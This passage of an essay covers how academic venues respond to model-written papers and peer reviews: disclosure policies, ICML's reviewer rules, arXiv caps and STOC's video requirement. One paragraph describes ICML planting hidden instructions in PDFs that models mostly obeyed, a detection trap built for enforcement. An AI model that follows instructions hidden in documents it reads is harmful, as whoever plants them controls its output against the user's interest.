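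Some of the 195 are probably false positives, since the detector flagged up to 2.2% of articles in months before ChatGPT's release. If it wrongly flagged 1% of all the articles, about 73 of the flags were mistakes, and the disclosure rate among the remaining 122 was about 5%. The researchers searched the acknowledgements for the names of particular models, so they would have missed an author who thanked "an AI tool". Neither problem is large enough to suggest that disclosure was common.

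The detector flagged 6.7% of invited commentaries and 2.2% of original research articles. Commentaries are the part of a medical journal most like writing on AI safety, because they argue for a position.

Authors have a reason not to disclose AI help, because disclosure can lower their scores and staying silent carries little risk. *AI Disclosure Without Protection* cites a controlled experiment in which disclosing AI help lowered the average rating of manuscripts and made evaluators disagree more, especially if the model had generated content rather than made small edits. The paper also examined 15 policy documents from ten publishers, conferences and other bodies. All ten organisations specified what authors must disclose, but the documents rarely explained how reviewers should interpret disclosures fairly.

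ICLR's experience in 2025 shows how hard it is to punish undisclosed use of models. Authors had to disclose any use, and ICLR (2025) announced that it would desk-reject papers (reject them without review) for extensive undisclosed use. Because detectors make mistakes, ICLR used them only to choose papers for senior reviewers to check, and acted only on concrete evidence such as false claims or invented references. This was fair to authors whose own writing a detector might flag, but it also meant that authors who carefully concealed a model's work escaped punishment.

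For the 2027 conference, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires a disclosure section in every paper. This changes the incentive a little, because an author who wants to hide a model's role now has to write something false instead of leaving something out. The policy requires authors to disclose LLM use for some research tasks and only recommends it for others. The table groups some of these tasks by part of the work.

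| Part of the work | Disclosure required | Disclosure recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Proposing or refining hypotheses | Brainstorming, discovering research topics |
| Producing reasons | Formulating mathematical claims, supplying critical ingredients of proofs | Searching for information |
| Judging | Interpreting results | Analysing existing literature |
| Wording | Translation, help with writing proofs | Drafting parts of the paper, editing for readability |

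ICLR's rules are mostly about reasoning, while LessWrong's are about wording. Under ICLR's rules, an author need not disclose that a model wrote the introduction, but must disclose that a model explained a surprising result, even if the author then wrote up the explanation by hand. Of the rules for authors, these come closest to requiring disclosure of who did the thinking. The main gap is in the first row, since authors would not have to disclose that a model picked the topic.

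The treatment of translation looks like a mistake. A researcher who writes a paper in Korean and has a model translate it into English must disclose that, while a native English speaker who has a model draft the same paragraphs need not. arXiv announced in November 2025 that new submissions would have to include an English version, so many authors have little choice about translating. If readers mark papers down for disclosed AI use, the rule will hurt these authors more than people who did less of their own thinking.

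The disclosures could help estimate two numbers that no detector can measure by itself. These are the unknowns in the earlier formula for the fraction of posts in which a model did most of the reasoning: how often this happens in mostly model-written text, and how often in mostly human text. ICLR publishes its submissions, so anyone could run a detector on each paper and compare the score with what its authors said about hypotheses, proofs and interpretation. This would give a first estimate of both numbers, from a conference where safety researchers publish, but it would depend on authors answering honestly and not simply pasting ICLR's sample statement.

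### What reviewers promise

ICML, another large machine-learning conference, asked 500 past reviewers which of two policies they preferred. According to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, the 74 who replied were quite evenly divided. So for 2026 it adopted both and offered reviewers a choice. Policy A prohibited any use of a model. Policy B let reviewers use one to understand the paper and polish their prose, but ICML's *LLM Policy* barred them from asking it for strengths and weaknesses, key points, an outline or a full review. Policy B allows help with reading and wording but leaves the judging to reviewers, which is about where a rule meant to protect epistemic agency should draw the line.

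*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML was able to enforce Policy A. For each paper, the organisers chose two phrases at random from their list of 170,000. They then hid an instruction in the paper's PDF, visible to a model but not to a person, to include both phrases in the review. There are about 14 billion possible pairs, so a reviewer would almost never use the right one by accident. In tests before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

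The trap caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, submitted by 506 people who had all agreed not to use a model. None of them had strongly preferred Policy B. ICML deleted the reviews and dismissed the 51 reviewers who had used a model for more than half of their reviews. It also desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because authors who had to review in return for submitting those papers had broken the rule.

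Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at 1 in 10,000. By comparison, a detector with that false positive rate for each text would wrongly flag about eight of 80,000 texts. People also checked every flagged review by hand, in case the reviewer had merely mentioned the hidden text.

The 1% is a minimum, and the real rate of violations is probably much higher. The trap was publicly known for almost the whole review period, and it caught only people who gave the PDF to a model and copied the answer nearly unchanged. It still caught 506 people, which is discouraging for any rule that relies on a promise.

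ICML said it wasn't judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. Some of the 506 reviewers may have read their assigned papers closely and formed their own opinions. *AI's latest casualty*, a LessWrong post about the case, argues that peer review breaks down when nobody can trace a judgment to the person responsible for it. A ban on models doesn't solve that problem, because a review with no sign of model use may still contain a judgment that a model produced.

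ICLR has a more promising rule for 2027. Reviewers submit an initial report without using AI, and may then have a model polish it. If the final version's content differs substantially from the initial report, ICLR treats this as misrepresentation and may reject every paper the reviewer has submitted. ICLR asks reviewers who polish over several rounds to share their prompts from each round. Authors don't see the initial report, so it can be rough.

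This rule creates a record of a person's judgment before a model can alter it. Someone could get an opinion from a model and retype it as their first report, but that takes some effort, and the people ICML caught were mostly trying to save effort. The paired reports would also be useful for research. Abdulhai and colleagues found that AI-generated reviews contained less criticism of unclear writing, but couldn't tell whether the model had removed the criticism or the reviewers had never had any. Researchers could find out by comparing each person's first report with their final review.

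NeurIPS is running an experiment on the same question. For each paper, it randomly assigns participating reviewers to work alone, with a model and minimal guidance, or with a model and more structured guidance. A reviewer can be in different groups for different papers, so the comparison won't depend on who chooses to use a model, as it did in the ICLR data.

### Surveys, position papers and theories about the future of AI

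Two archives went further and restricted kinds of writing that had become easy to generate. In October 2025, *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that researchers could submit survey and position papers to arXiv's computer science section only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. According to The Decoder, arXiv's reasons were that models had made these papers easy to mass-produce, many of the surveys were little more than annotated bibliographies, and volunteer moderators couldn't check their quality. arXiv said that it had never officially accepted either type, and that moderators had let them in at their discretion.

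In November 2025 SocArXiv, a preprint archive for the social sciences, stopped accepting papers about AI models, tests of them, proposals for new ones, and "theories about the future of AI". Its director, Cohen (2026), explains that the pause was meant to reduce moderators' workload, push authors of such papers towards other outlets and leave time to write a policy. The archive still considered empirical studies of AI in society case by case, and made exceptions for work that a peer-reviewed journal had accepted.

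Both rules strongly affect AI safety because so much of the field's argument appears in these forms. A paper arguing that a system trained to be helpful could still seek power is a position paper. One that compares proposals for controlling such a system is a survey, and a forecast of when such a system might arrive is a theory about the future of AI. arXiv still accepts ordinary research papers without prior review, so a safety researcher can post an experiment there but may have to wait months for a conference's decision before posting an argument.

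Neither arXiv's rules nor SocArXiv's depended on who had done the thinking behind a paper. A philosopher who spent a year writing a position paper by hand faces the same delay at arXiv as someone who generated one in an afternoon. SocArXiv's pause applied only to certain topics, so it didn't stop a model-written paper on rent control. Elazar and Antoniak found that most of arXiv's model-written text was in papers that weren't reviews, so the rule on surveys can't remove much of it. Models also write some of the peer reviews that arXiv now relies on, judging by the ICLR reviews that Pangram flagged.

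These rules save moderators' time, as intended. Safety researchers can still publish their arguments on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, but fewer machine-learning researchers will see them there, and fewer of those who disagree will reply. Anyone measuring model-written text in arXiv's position papers will also have to allow for the change. If the share of model-written text fell after October 2025, the most likely reason would be that reviewers had screened the papers before arXiv posted them.

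When SocArXiv ended its pause, it chose to keep people in charge of screening. Cohen writes that its moderators "insist on making human judgments" and won't defer to automated systems, even though the archive has few ways to speed up their work. The new policy, from March 2026, is meant to reduce model-generated content and encourage honest disclosure. Cohen is content for some papers to go elsewhere, such as aiXiv, an archive that accepts research by language models.

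### Limits on the number of submissions

On 1 October 2026 arXiv capped submissions in every field at two per person per month, with no more than three active at a time. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) explains that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, so moderators only had to restrain the few who far exceeded it. Models have removed that limit. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, which generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

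Dietterich said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a relatively small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers, and that this could delay other people's work by days or weeks. arXiv had already made it harder for newcomers to join in January 2026, when it began requiring an endorsement from an established author. Before then, an academic email address was enough.

A paper counts toward the cap only for the person who submits it. The blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get around the cap by having different coauthors submit, and arXiv itself advises coauthors to coordinate. Suppose 95 people submit one paper each in a month and five people submit ten each, 145 in total. If those five keep to the cap of two, the total falls to 105, but it stays at 145 if each has four coauthors who submit the other eight papers.

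A cap can also distort the model-written share. Suppose models drafted all 50 of the prolific authors' papers and 19 of the other 95. If everyone obeys the cap, the share falls from 48% to 28%, although no author has changed how they write or think.

In October, the first month of the cap, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4.4% more than in September, compared with average growth of 2.8% a month over the previous two years. One month isn't enough to judge the policy, since the total might have risen faster without it. But Contaldi found that two-thirds of the growth in mathematics came from more authors rather than more papers per author. If mathematics is typical, the cap was unlikely to have a large effect.

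Avasthi (2026) objects to arXiv's cap on submissions, which applies to everyone even though submissions to cs.AI grew more than sixfold in two years while other categories doubled. A paper mill can get around the cap by rotating its submitters, while a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work has to wait. Rejected submissions also count towards the limit, so authors may hold back anything a moderator might dislike. Avasthi's main complaint is that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much volunteers can read rather than on how much science people are doing. Avasthi considers it still human science when a scientist's AI agents run analyses overnight, because the scientist chooses the questions and judges the results.

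The post is a fair example of its own argument. Avasthi disclosed that Claude had organised a spoken or typed rant into a draft, which Avasthi then argued with and revised.

Avasthi would rather have machines screen papers. Papers that link their claims to data, code and records of what AI tools did would go through quickly, and papers with nothing readers can check would wait. This could work well for experiments, but it suits conceptual arguments about AI risk much less because they have no instrument readings. The nearest equivalent would be the author's drafts and conversations with a model.

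Moderators and readers both have limited time. Better software could take over much of the moderators' work, but researchers would still have only so many hours to read, and a paper that nobody reads adds nothing to what people understand. Limited reading time isn't a strong reason for a preprint server to turn papers away, since it can store far more than anyone reads. It is a better reason for conferences to limit submissions, because they promise each paper a reviewer.

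ICLR limits authorship in two ways for 2027. Nobody may be an author of more than 20 papers, or of more than one paper that lacks an author qualified to review. To qualify, an author needs at least one accepted paper at a recognised machine-learning venue. If someone exceeds either limit, ICLR rejects their papers at random until they are within it.

ICLR reports that about 20% of submissions in 2026 had no author on the reviewing side, and that about 40% of those had authors with more than one such paper. The second limit would therefore have affected at most 8% of submissions that year, though ICLR expected much higher numbers for 2027. The limit seems a reasonable way to share out reviewers' time, but random rejection ignores how well the authors thought, and the limit applies only to groups in which everybody is new to the field. Many people who come to AI safety from philosophy or policy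 are in that position.

### Asking authors to explain their work

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has a rule aimed at authors' understanding of their work. Its programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but each submission needs a video in which an author explains the work. Nobody may submit more than five papers, and all submissions are public under their authors' names.

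Submissions still roughly doubled, from about 800 at each of the previous two conferences to 1,665 on STOC's public list in November 2026. Either the video requirement deterred few people, or models had produced so many new results that the total rose anyway. The rule seems to have failed to reduce volume, but that was only part of its purpose. It also lets reviewers watch someone explain the proof. If an author explains the easy steps confidently but hurries past the hard one, reviewers know to check that step.

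A video is a weaker test of understanding than a conversation because an author can read out a model-written script and post the best of several recordings, and nobody can interrupt to ask why a lemma is needed. Videos may also be harder on people who speak English less fluently than they write it, and this group gains most from models as writing tools. Like any test of understanding, a video can't show who had the idea.

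A group of theoretical computer scientists wants hiring committees to use the stronger test. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, November 2026) relays their advice to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any earlier ones, and to find out how well the candidate understands them. A candidate would then gain nothing from a fourth recent paper and have less reason to write it, whereas arXiv's cap only makes people wait. The interview is also live, so a candidate who can't say what would happen if an assumption failed will have trouble hiding it.

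Such tests are possible only where reviewers have time for them. A committee with five finalists can question each for an hour. If STOC's videos last ten minutes, watching all 1,665 would take about 280 hours, which a programme committee can divide among its members. Interviewing one author per paper for ten minutes, for every paper that arXiv received in October, would take about 7,000 hours, or a month's work for 44 people.
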